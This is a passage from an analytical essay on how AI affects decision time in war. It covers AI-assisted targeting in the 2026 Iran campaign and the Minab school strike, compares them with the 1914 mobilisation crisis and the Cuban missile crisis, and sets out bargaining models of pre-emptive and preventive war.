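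More time would have helped Petrov only up to a point, because he did not wait for certainty. He made his report while missiles could still have been in the air, relying on what he knew about American plans and the faults of his own equipment. A commentary for RSIS by Dennis Phua adds a case from 1995, when Russian leaders had to judge whether a rocket launched from Norway was a threat. They held back, and it was a scientific rocket. Phua says that neither episode proves AI will cause a similar crisis.

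The effect of AI in Petrov's case would have depended on which part of the assessment it took over, although the table would show only that the assessment was shorter. AI might have prevented the alarm altogether if it had learned to recognise sunlight on clouds. If it had instead passed the warning straight to the Soviet leadership, it would have saved time by removing the officer who doubted the warning.

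Earlier warning can also make governments act earlier. Phua points out that leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to decide what an opponent intends. A government might move ships or consult its allies while it is still unsure, and the opponent might see this as preparation for war. Analysts would then have the opponent's reaction to explain while they were still working on the original warning.

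### Where the saved time goes

Talbert doubts that armies will spend the time they save on thinking. Commanders tend to judge officers by targets and speed, which are easy to measure, and an officer gets no credit for spending an hour on doubts that don't change the decision. Talbert calls the resulting problem the triage trap. The software has already filtered out all but one possible target, so the officer can only approve or reject the one that remains. He distinguishes this from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers have studied in experiments. An officer with automation bias sees several possible targets but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends.

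He gives a small example from a training exercise. Software monitoring a hotel's cameras missed a man who left by a side door with his head down, and moved that camera's footage down its list. When another sensor suggested that the man had gone, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised him by his uneven walk. The analyst could do this because the exercise allowed enough time and the second sensor gave a reason to look.

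The increase in American targeting that Steckler's official described, to 5,000 targets a day, was at least fiftyfold. If the staff stayed the same size, the time they had for each target fell by at least 98 per cent.

That figure is a little unfair to the software, which does work that people used to do. Suppose a headquarters once spent two hours on each of 100 targets, with 110 minutes going on collecting and arranging information and ten on judgement. If software takes over all 110 minutes, the same staff can spend:

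- 120 minutes judging each target if there are still 100 a day
- 12 minutes each if there are 1,000
- 2.4 minutes each if there are 5,000

With these invented numbers, AI leaves more time for judgement if the headquarters handles fewer than 1,200 targets a day, and less if it handles more. Both sides of the argument can therefore be right about the same software, depending on how many targets its owner wants to handle.

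The best-known allegation of such a trade comes from Gaza. Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target proposed by a system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputed his account of how it used the system. Talbert also treats the case as contested and says his argument doesn't depend on it.

### Operation Epic Fury

The American air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This was more than twice the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

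In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Palantir's Maven system combined radar signals, satellite and drone pictures and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. He said it then worked out which American unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed how to do it, including the direction of attack and the munitions, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The military described tools that "help us sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026).

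A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't measure how long officers thought about each target, since many people worked at once and some of the targets were old. Officials had been developing targets in Iran for years, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. Those additions gave reviewers much more to check just before the deadline.

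The pace later slowed. The 13,000 strikes of the first 38 days averaged about 340 a day, far below the 5,000 targets Maven could reportedly process. Aircraft and munitions probably limited the campaign more than analysis did. If so, headquarters could have spent longer on most targets without reducing the number of strikes, at least after the first days.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, KEYT reported.

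The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. The investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks, according to ProPublica. President Trump blamed Iran on 7 March without giving evidence. Within days, an American official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had still not directly accepted blame or formally released its findings (Associated Press, 2026).

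There is also fairly good evidence that outdated intelligence contributed. KEYT's sources said the military had believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The school stood on land that was once part of the base. By 2017 walls and separate entrances apparently divided the two, and a 2018 satellite picture showed a football pitch and playground markings.

Most of what the public knows about AI's part comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September 2026, which relied on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarised it. The headline goes further than the officials did. They described several failures:

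- An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main intelligence database.
- Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site.
- The pace of the campaign condensed hours of building and checking target lists into minutes, with Maven's help. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to notice that the information on Minab was out of date, and it did not.

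Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It later updated Maven so that it can recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The update doesn't prove that the earlier version caused the strike, since the company may just have seen a useful improvement.

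Others had already argued that people were at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported this in March, citing its own sources, and warned that automation could allow deadly errors on a larger scale. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof compared the Minab strike with two American strikes in Afghanistan that predate Claude. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

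If the officials' account is right, Minab was a failure of independent checking. An analyst who spent a whole day reviewing the target using only the main database would probably still have approved it, because the record was wrong. A few minutes with a recent satellite picture could have saved the school. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check another source, and the military had cut most of the people whose job that was.

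Maven could have made this worse, because staff who think the software has checked a record may not check it themselves. Talbert considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. But not enough of the inquiry is public to show that the officers who approved the strike made this mistake.

#### Could software have caught the error?

Some targeting experts want more automation after Minab, The Decoder reports. Software could compare every proposed target with a public service such as Google Maps and send the odd ones to a person. If it flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 targets and each took 20 minutes to review, the reviews would need about 17 hours, or about two hours for a team of eight. This is probably the best use of AI in the episode, because it makes an independent check quick enough to do on every target.

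Other evidence on Maven's accuracy is less encouraging. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon figures published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, its rate fell below 30 per cent. Models have improved a great deal since then. At Minab, though, the building was exactly where the records put it, so the difficulty was not in recognising objects.

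Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, sees no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair challenge to Maven's supporters, who have promised both. The rise in deaths is weaker evidence that AI causes harm, because a military that strikes more targets will usually kill more civilians even if its error rate stays the same. To tell whether the software or the number of strikes explains the rise, an investigator would need to compare civilian deaths per strike, for similar kinds of target, with and without the software.

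#### The September hearing

Witnesses raised these worries in Congress on 16 September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control because AI leaves less time to step in, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing was apparently the one listed as the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission's five witnesses included people from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir. Their warning fits the officials' account of Minab, which Bloomberg published a few days later, but it was expert opinion about a risk and did not establish what had happened in Iran.

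### Who sets the deadline

In a missile attack, the attacker sets the deadline, so AI can give leaders more time only by letting them start deciding earlier. It does this when software detects or explains the attack sooner, faster or better-hidden attacks don't cancel out the time gained, and leaders hold off visible military moves while they check the warning. Trust in a second-strike force, which could retaliate even after an attack, still helps more than any of these.

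The United States set its own deadline at Minab. It had reasons to strike quickly on the first day, because surprise wears off and Iranian commanders and mobile launchers could move. But a walled compound stays where it is, so postponing its review to the second or third day would have done the campaign very little harm, unless planners expected the base to be used for something important in the meantime. Talbert makes a similar distinction between missile defence, where some safeguards have to be relaxed, and deliberate strikes, where he would keep parts of the process slow. Rules that require a pause are one way to do that.

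A headquarters that sets its own deadlines can decide how to use the hours AI saves. People have more time to decide if the number of targets stays roughly the same and they use those hours to consult sources the software hasn't used. They have less if commanders add targets until the hours are gone, or cut the staff who used to do the checking. Central Command appears to have added targets in this way on the opening day of the war, and Hegseth had already cut the staff.

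The Pentagon could find out fairly easily whether AI leaves decision-makers less time or more. Maven could log how many minutes a person spends on each target, how often that person opens a source outside the main database, and how many proposed targets people reject. If the minutes per target fell while the software got faster, the military would be using the saved time to speed up operations. A very low rejection rate would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that the software was good or that nobody had time to disagree with it.

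## What 1914 shows about mobilisation plans and striking first

In the summer of 1914 Europe's governments set deadlines for one another, whereas the American military set its own at Minab. In thirteen days a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia grew into a war among five of Europe's six great powers. People made all the decisions, and most took hours or days. But generals in several capitals told their ministers that a day's delay could be disastrous.

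### Armies on rails

Mobilisation means calling up, equipping and moving an army for war. In peacetime, the continental powers kept only some of their soldiers in uniform. The rest were reservists, who had finished their service and gone back to farms and factories. When the order came, a reservist reported to a depot, collected his rifle, joined his regiment and took a train towards the frontier. An army could multiply its strength this way in two weeks, according to Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984).

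According to Barbara Tuchman's history *The Guns of August*, one German army corps, about 40,000 men with their horses and guns, needed 140 trains. At one train every ten minutes, a railway line took about 23 hours to carry it. An army that started a day late would therefore be short of roughly one corps at the end of each line. General Joseph Joffre, the French commander, warned his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists.

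Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. General Alfred von Schlieffen had wanted to send most of the army west, defeat France in about six weeks, and then move the troops east before Russia was ready. Russia would need longer to prepare because its distances were enormous and its recruits gathered as much as 200 miles behind the front, as HuffPost's *The lamps are going out all over Europe* describes. Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke, kept the basic idea, though The Strategy Bridge's *A Re-examination of the Schlieffen Plan* argues that he misread it as a plan for a war on two fronts. Whatever dispute started the war, Germany would begin by invading France. Because the plan relied on Russia being slow, every day of early Russian preparation reduced the time Germany had to win in the west.

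The German route ran through Belgium, where the fortified city of Liège controlled a vital railway junction. Moltke needed to capture Liège before the Belgians could prepare their defence or blow up its bridges and tunnels. Russia and France could mobilise and then wait behind their borders, but Germany's plan sent soldiers into Belgium and Luxembourg as soon as mobilisation began. The planners kept the Liège attack so secret that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not know about it, and perhaps the Kaiser didn't either.

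Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, wanted to put pressure on Austria without threatening Germany, so on 28 July he announced that Russia would mobilise against Austria alone. The generals then told him they had no plan for this. Trains carrying men south would disrupt the timetable for the German frontier, and General Yanushkevich, the chief of staff, warned that a general mobilisation could not follow a partial one. Sazonov had to choose between mobilising against both empires and backing down. Van Evera suspects the generals exaggerated the difficulty, since they thought a partial mobilisation was dangerous and did not want ministers to order one.

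### From ultimatum to world war

- **23 July.** Austria gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands. Vienna and Berlin hoped to present Europe with an accomplished fact before anyone could intervene.
- **24–26 July.** Russia's ministers decided to stand by Serbia, and the army began secret preparations on the night of the 25th. Russian leaders feared that Germany could call up much of its army by personal letter without anyone noticing. France began its own preparations. Serbia accepted most of the demands, but Austria broke off relations.
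- **27 July.** German intelligence concluded that Russia was preparing for war. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, still told the French ambassador that Germany would not mobilise if Russia did so only against Austria.
- **28 July.** Austria declared war on Serbia. A German diplomat explained that it wanted to forestall mediation. Austria's own chief of staff did not expect to be able to invade until about 12 August.
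- **29 July.** Tsar Nicholas II signed two orders, one for partial and one for general mobilisation, as Mental Floss's *The Opening Shots of The Great War* recounts. He let the general one go ahead, then cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser. The partial one stood. Moltke warned Bethmann that Germany's position was getting worse from day to day. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, warned Germany that Britain would probably join a continental war.
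- **30 July.** At about 3 a.m. Bethmann urged Vienna to accept a negotiated settlement. That afternoon Sazonov, who feared that Germany was using the delay to prepare in secret, persuaded the tsar to order general mobilisation after all.
- **31 July.** The German ambassador stormed into the Russian foreign ministry with a red mobilisation poster, a scene in Mental Floss's *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*. Berlin gave Russia 12 hours to stop and France 18 hours to say whether it would stay neutral.
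- **1 August.** France and Germany mobilised. Germany declared war on Russia and sent troops into Luxembourg. Officials in the Prussian war ministry were indignant that Germany had lost a day by not mobilising on 30 July.
- **2–3 August.** Germany gave Belgium 12 hours to let its army through, and Belgium refused. Germany then declared war on France, reasoning that it could not let the French choose when to attack.
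- **4 August.** German troops crossed into Belgium on their way to Liège, and Britain declared war. German planners had expected Britain to stay out or arrive too late to matter.

Van Evera calculated that a government could gain at most two to four days by going first, because opponents usually noticed secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response in one or two days. Many leaders thought that a delay of one to three days would matter, so the gain seemed worth having. But Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought at one point that Germany could mobilise two or three days after Russia and still finish first.

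Much of the hurry was also unnecessary. Austria took 25 days after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to send Serbia an ultimatum, then gave it two days to answer. Austria declared war about two weeks before it could invade. Diplomats could have negotiated during those two weeks with almost no military disadvantage to Austria, but Austria declared war early to stop them.

### Timetables and the cult of the offensive

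The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", and later called a book on the subject *War by Timetable*. On this view, few leaders wanted a general war in July 1914, but each country had a mobilisation plan that worked only if it started promptly, so when one mobilised, others did too.

Van Evera argues that the timetables seemed so important in 1914 because generals and ministers believed that attackers had the advantage. He calls this belief the "cult of the offensive". Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had in fact strengthened the defence, and a day's head start is worth little if defenders can hold their ground. In his view, the belief also explains why Germany felt it had to win quickly and why governments saw so much danger in small changes in the size of armies.

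Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, used arithmetic to argue that better guns helped the attacker. Suppose 2,000 men attack 1,000, and each man fires one bullet a minute. The attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times as fast, the difference rises to 10,000.

Foch mistakenly counted bullets rather than hits, and so missed that faster-firing guns help the side that is harder to hit. Suppose, using invented figures, that one bullet in 50 hits a man crossing open ground, but only one in 500 hits a man in a trench, and that 2,000 attackers need five minutes to cross. If we ignore the defenders' own losses, 1,000 defenders who each fire one shot a minute hit 100 attackers during the crossing. With guns that fire ten times as fast, they hit 1,000, half the attacking force.

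Jack Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) traces these beliefs largely to the military organisations themselves. Attacking gives officers more control over events and makes them more important to their governments. In France, an offensive strategy also protected the professional army from politicians who wanted to rely more on reservists. If Snyder is right, general staffs had a stake in what they told ministers about whether attack or defence was stronger.

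Van Evera says the motives of 1914 cannot be settled for certain, and he concludes that the war was pre-emptive only "in some modest measure". France's conduct is good evidence for this caution. It pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the frontier so that nobody could accuse it of starting the war, and it did not order full mobilisation until Germany had sent its ultimatum. A government that thought every hour was decisive would have been unlikely to do either.

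### Did the leaders lose control?

The historian Marc Trachtenberg has long argued that statesmen in 1914 understood very well that a general mobilisation would lead to war. He made this case in a 1990 article, "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914", and returned to the subject in Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues' *New Light on 1914?* (2017). He points out that Russia hid its first preparations, which would have made no sense if its leaders had thought them harmless. A Russian document of 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm the enemy while the army got ready.

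Some evidence points the other way. Sazonov apparently thought that Russia could mobilise without Germany finding out at once, even though the order had to go up on posters in the street. The Italian historian Luigi Albertini, whom Van Evera quotes, thought this mistake made Sazonov readier to give the order. Sazonov probably knew that mobilisation would lead to war if Germany learned of it, but he misjudged how soon Germany would find out.

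The Kaiser's attempt to change the plan on 1 August is the best-known case of a government constrained by its mobilisation timetable. A misleading telegram from London suggested that France might stay neutral, so Wilhelm asked Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke told him it could not be done and would produce a "disorganized mob". But according to Tuchman, the general in charge of the railways was offended by this verdict on his department, and later wrote a book to show that he could have sent four of the seven armies east by 15 August. The timetable was rigid because the army had chosen to keep only one, after Moltke's staff stopped updating the plan for an eastern campaign in 1913.

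Many of the soldiers also had less faith in a quick victory than the cult of the offensive implies. As early as 1905, Moltke predicted that a war with France alone would be long and exhausting. *The New History of World War I*, by the political scientist Keir Lieber, goes further, arguing that German leaders knowingly provoked the war to dominate Europe and never lost control of events. If so, timetables would explain little about why the war began. But Moltke's doubts about a quick victory did not make him willing to wait, because he thought Germany would do worse in a later war.

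Other crises also suggest that the railways do not fully explain the war. *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a round table on Cambridge Blog, noted that governments had got through earlier Balkan crises without a general war. In 1912 Austria secretly mobilised troops on the Russian border, and the Russian army was horrified to discover this, but no war followed. Trains were no slower in 1914, so the difference must lie mostly in what governments wanted and had promised one another.

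#### Alliances

Scott Sagan examined the role of alliance promises in *1914 Revisited* (1986). He agreed that all the war plans relied on rapid attacks that left no time for diplomacy, but he thought that alliances had given the armies sound reasons to plan that way. If Germany sent most of its army against France, Russia could help France only by quickly attacking Germany from the east. Similarly, Germany could not protect Austria just by defending German soil.

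Preventing such crises by having every army plan only for defence raises a serious problem, because a state with weaker allies would have to abandon those allies. Van Evera's account of Britain shows the harm in planning for attack instead. Grey had no defensive measures to recommend to Russia, because all of Russia's preparations served an attack. He could ask the Russians to remain unprepared, which they would have refused, or let them go ahead.

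#### Preferences

Jack Levy tried to establish what each government wanted, in a 1990 article called "Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914". German leaders, in his view, would have liked best a local war in which Austria punished Serbia. Next came a continental war against Russia and France, then a negotiated peace, and last a world war that included Britain. Van Evera puts continental and world war in the same places relative to peace. Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the 2017 forum, thinks Germany preferred a continental war even to a local one. (Fear of Russia's growing strength had much to do with this, and Bethmann later admitted that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense", as Jarausch's *The Illusion of Limited War* (1969) records.)

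If Levy is right, British neutrality mattered more than any timetable, because it decided whether Germany was heading for its second choice or its last. Van Evera thinks Bethmann changed course in the early hours of 30 July, and tried to stop the war, because he realised that Britain would probably fight. Trachtenberg stresses the news that Russia had begun to mobilise against Austria, which convinced Bethmann that the Russians weren't bluffing. Van Evera's reading implies that Grey should have given his warning a week earlier, while Trachtenberg's implies that Russia's mobilisation, though dangerous, briefly helped the cause of peace by making Germany take the risk of war seriously.

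Trachtenberg accepts as "largely correct" the argument that Russia's general mobilisation then cut the negotiations short. He only denies that diplomacy had been going well until the military interrupted it. Almost nobody had worked out what terms might satisfy Austria and still leave Serbia independent. On this evidence, political choices brought Europe to the edge of war on 29 July, and mobilisation left only hours to turn back.

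### How often fear of attack starts a war

Pre-emptive wars are rarer than the fame of the July crisis might suggest. In a 1995 article, "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth", the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980. He counted a war as pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked in the short term. This excluded cases where a state struck first for the sake of surprise in a war it wanted anyway. Reiter found three pre-emptive wars, or about 4 per cent: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's war of 1967. Even that count may be too high, because the classification of the First World War is disputed.

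A calculation based on the reasoning in Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* helps to explain why there are so few preemptive wars. Suppose two equally strong states are quarrelling over territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. Each has an even chance of winning, so it can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from war and should accept any peaceful share above 30. If striking first raises the attacker's chance of winning to 60 per cent, each state will demand at least 60 − 20 = 40. These demands add up to 80, so the states can still divide the territory peacefully. If striking first raises the chance to 75 per cent, each will demand at least 55, and no division can satisfy both because the demands add up to 110. In this example, peace becomes impossible only when the gain from striking first is larger than the cost of the war to each side.

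Such a large advantage is unusual, but a smaller one still leaves fewer settlements that both sides prefer to war. In the example, a ten-point advantage halves the range of acceptable deals, from 30–70 to 40–60. Autonomous weapons could therefore make wars more likely even if they caused none that Reiter would count as pre-emptive.

Other counts are higher because they include preventive wars as well as pre-emptive ones. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, classed between 15 and 26 of 79 major wars since Napoleon (19 to 33 per cent) as one or the other. He used a different list of wars from Reiter's, so we can't simply subtract one figure from the other. Still, the gap suggests that governments go to war more often over threats they foresee in a few years than over attacks they think are imminent.

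States also let opportunities to attack pass, and Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of opportunity* (1984) concludes that they usually do. In 1905 Russia had just lost a war to Japan and faced a revolution at home, so it could have done little to help France. Germany did not attack, and nine years later it fought both countries when they were much stronger. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union either. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, an American defence study, reports that the idea of preventive war "never got a serious hearing" in Washington and attributes this mainly to a moral aversion to starting wars.

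#### Israel in 1967

In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into the Sinai desert, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel called up its reservists, who made up most of its army and could not be kept from their jobs for long without damaging the economy. As in 1914, mobilisation limited how long the government could wait.

The cabinet still waited almost two weeks after the closure of the straits, partly because Washington asked it to. On the morning of 5 June the Israeli air force attacked. It destroyed about 300 Egyptian aircraft that day, most of them on the ground, and Israel won the war in six days. Striking first gave Israel a very large advantage. Without control of the air, it would probably have lost many more soldiers.

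Menachem Begin, who had been in the Israeli cabinet in 1967, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove Egypt was about to attack. American intelligence had expected Israel to win no matter who struck first. The case still fits Reiter's definition, which depends on what the attacker believed, but it doesn't show that waiting would have been a disaster.

Six years later Israel had the same choice and held back. On the morning of 6 October 1973 its leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff wanted to bomb first. Golda Meir, the prime minister, refused, largely because she feared that the United States would not help a country that seemed to have started the war. A similar fear led France to withdraw its troops ten kilometres from the border in 1914. Reiter argues that political consequences like these are a main reason pre-emption is rare.

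### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy, who had recently read *The Guns of August*, was shown photographs of Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba by his advisers. Most of the early discussion was about bombing the missiles, and Kennedy said that day that the United States would certainly take them out. If he had needed to choose that evening, he would probably have ordered an air strike.

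The Soviet government did not know that Kennedy had found out about the missiles, so he could spend six days debating in secret. Several things changed the advice he received. McNamara doubted that missiles in Cuba altered the balance of nuclear forces much. George Ball, a senior diplomat, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. The Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile, and any that survived might be fired. A naval blockade would give Khrushchev time to reconsider, and the president could still bomb later if it failed. The military chiefs continued to favour an attack, but by 20 October the president had settled on the blockade, which he announced two days later.

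On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. An early attack could have gone very badly. Historians later learned that about 40,000 Soviet troops were on the island, several times the American estimate, with short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Kennedy said in December that if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours, he would probably not have chosen "as prudently as we finally did".

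The Cuban missile crisis is the best single case for a longer decision window, but time alone does not explain its outcome. It lasted thirteen days from the photographs to Khrushchev's announcement, the same time that passed in 1914 between the Austrian ultimatum and Britain's declaration of war. Kennedy's advisers used the first six days to compare options, while the governments of 1914 spent much of their time preparing to carry out the option they already had. Those governments also kept issuing deadlines, whereas Kennedy chose a step that put off the hardest decision.

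Delay was also dangerous. Soviet crews used the extra days to get more missiles ready to fire. On 27 October a Soviet officer in Cuba ordered an American U-2 spy plane shot down without Moscow's approval, and the same day another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Kennedy decided not to retaliate for the lost plane. If he had earlier given his commanders authority to respond automatically, they might have done so before he could decide.

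### Where the comparison with AI holds

#### Rigid plans

AI would have solved much of the railway problem. Moltke's staff revised its timetable once a year, whereas modern software could draft a new one in a few hours, whether for the east, the west or half the army. Generals with such software would be less likely to tell their government that they had no plan for what it wanted to do.

But planners in 1914 left out options mainly because they thought them unwise. Software does not remove that problem if officers decide which options it may offer. Moltke's refusal would also have been harder to challenge if it had come with a calculation that no minister had time to check.

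The rigidity of the 1914 plans could return at a lower level, in the rules that determine when drones and missile defences fire. Commanders set these rules in advance, as armies once set their railway schedules, and in a flash war the two sides' rules would trigger each other in seconds rather than days. A government can lower this risk by keeping some forces that still work if they start late, which Germany lacked in 1914.

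#### Secrecy between soldiers and ministers

Bethmann tried to manage a crisis without knowing that his army would enter Belgium at once. A modern minister could similarly not know when a missile defence system switches to automatic fire, or how much evidence triggers an alarm in a warning system. These details are secret and technical, so ministers may not think to ask about them. The United States has a safeguard that Germany lacked, because Pentagon policy requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before the military builds and fields them, although a later software update can make a review out of date.

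Secrecy between rivals could also get worse. Sazonov's ministry tried to keep Russia's general mobilisation quiet, and the Russians told only their allies that it had begun, according to Manfried Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*. But posters went up and men boarded trains, and Berlin had firm news of it in less than a day. If an army changes the settings on its drones, its rivals may see nothing. An opponent can't be provoked by a change it never notices, but Russia mobilised partly because it feared German preparations that it could not see.

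#### Belief in the offensive

Hegseth's claim that "speed wins" resembles Foch's reasoning. People who argue this way, as Foch did, tend to count how much faster their own side will act and forget that the same technology helps an opponent who is waiting for them.

Nobody yet knows whether military AI favours attack or defence. In Ukraine, drones have made crossing open ground extremely dangerous, which has often helped the defender. But a surprise drone attack on parked aircraft would resemble the Israeli strike of 1967. The answer may well differ between a land front, an air base and a computer network, in which case a general belief that attack has the advantage would be wrong for at least one of them.

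The link between offensive advantage and war is also weaker than the example of 1914 suggests. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, found mixed evidence for it over three and a half centuries, so we should hesitate to predict a war from the technology alone. Moltke pressed for war though he had little confidence that attacking would bring a quick victory, so teaching generals to doubt their weapons may not prevent war if they believe that waiting is worse.

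#### Nuclear retaliation

The largest difference is that no government in 1914 had a second-strike force. German leaders could hope to defeat France in weeks and Russia in months, and the Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell. A leader facing missile submarines could not hope for such a quick victory. Fearon observes that the nuclear age has coincided with peace among the great powers.

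A frightened government with nuclear weapons can also protect itself without preparing an attack, by sending more submarines to sea, where they are harder to destroy. Russia had no similar option in 1914, because nearly everything its army could do to protect itself from Germany also prepared it to invade.

The difference is much smaller for conventional forces, since leaders may think they can fight with them without using nuclear weapons. If two nuclear powers had drone swarms facing each other across a disputed sea, an ally might be in Grey's position, with no purely defensive step to suggest. The ally could ask for one in advance, for example by getting its partner to agree how far the drones would withdraw in a crisis while still protecting the partner's coast.

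## Would a state attack to stop a rival's lead in AI?

Moltke preferred a war in 1914 to a later one because he expected Russia to keep growing stronger. Leaders who thought a rival was about to gain a permanent lead in AI could reason the same way. If the Chinese government believed the United States was a year from such a lead, it would have a motive to act within the year, even if it saw no sign of an American attack. Washington would have the same motive if China were ahead.

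Fighting destroys some of what the two sides are quarrelling over, so some peaceful division would nearly always leave both better off. A motive to attack is therefore not enough to explain a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argues that states can fail to agree on such a division when power is shifting, because of a commitment problem. The rising state can't credibly promise not to use its future strength, which can make its rival prefer war now.

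### A promise nobody can enforce

Fearon suggests that in 1914, Russian leaders who feared a German attack might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans. The promise would have been useless because everyone already knew that a stronger Russia could push harder and Austria-Hungary would have to put up with it. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* adds that both states in this position would prefer a reliable guarantee to a destructive war.

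In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept". It can have this fear without thinking its rival is unusually greedy or expecting an invasion. China, for example, might never expect American troops in Beijing but still fear having to give way in every later dispute.

A simple model shows how far power has to shift before this leads to war. Suppose two states share something worth 1 point a year, such as influence over a region, and one of them is declining. Let *w* be what war is worth to the declining state each year, which is its chance of winning minus its losses from fighting. *w* is never below zero, because the state can always give in. Let *d* be the weight the state gives each year compared with the year before. If *d* is 0.9, a point next year is worth 0.9 today, and a point every year for ever is worth 10.

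If the declining state fights today, it can expect *w* every year from now on. If it waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole point this year. From next year the rival will concede only as much as the declining state could then get by fighting. The declining state therefore prefers war now when:

*w* today / (1 − *d*) > 1 + *d* × *w* tomorrow / (1 − *d*)

which simplifies to:

*w* today − *d* × *w* tomorrow > 1 − *d*

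Here are four cases with invented numbers:

| Chance of winning today | Chance next year | Cost | *d* | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.1 | War |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.1 | Bargain |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | No war |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | Bargain |

In the first row, war is worth 5 points in total to the declining state, and the best peaceful offer is worth 1.9. In the second, the best offer is worth 5.05, so a very generous rival can narrowly avoid a war. In the third, the declining state would lose as much by fighting as it could hope to win, so it gives way no matter how far it expects to decline.

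The last row is less intuitive because the far-sighted government is the one that attacks in this model. A government that cares only half as much about each year as about the one before keeps the peace, because this year's concession matters more to it than later losses.

The speed of the shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2 over eight years, by 0.05 a year, instead of all at once. The left side then starts at 0.095 and gets smaller each year, so the two states can avoid war at every step. Avoiding war would still be hard, since the rising state would have to concede 95 per cent of everything in dispute in the first year.

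Powell's more general rule, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. The advantage of striking first works the same way, because a state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

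Whether a state would attack also depends on how long the damage from a war lasts. The table uses Powell's assumption that fighting permanently destroys part of the prize. In Fearon's version, a state suffers the loss only once, so a very patient government gives it little weight and will fight over much smaller shifts in power. Powell's assumption seems better suited to nuclear war.

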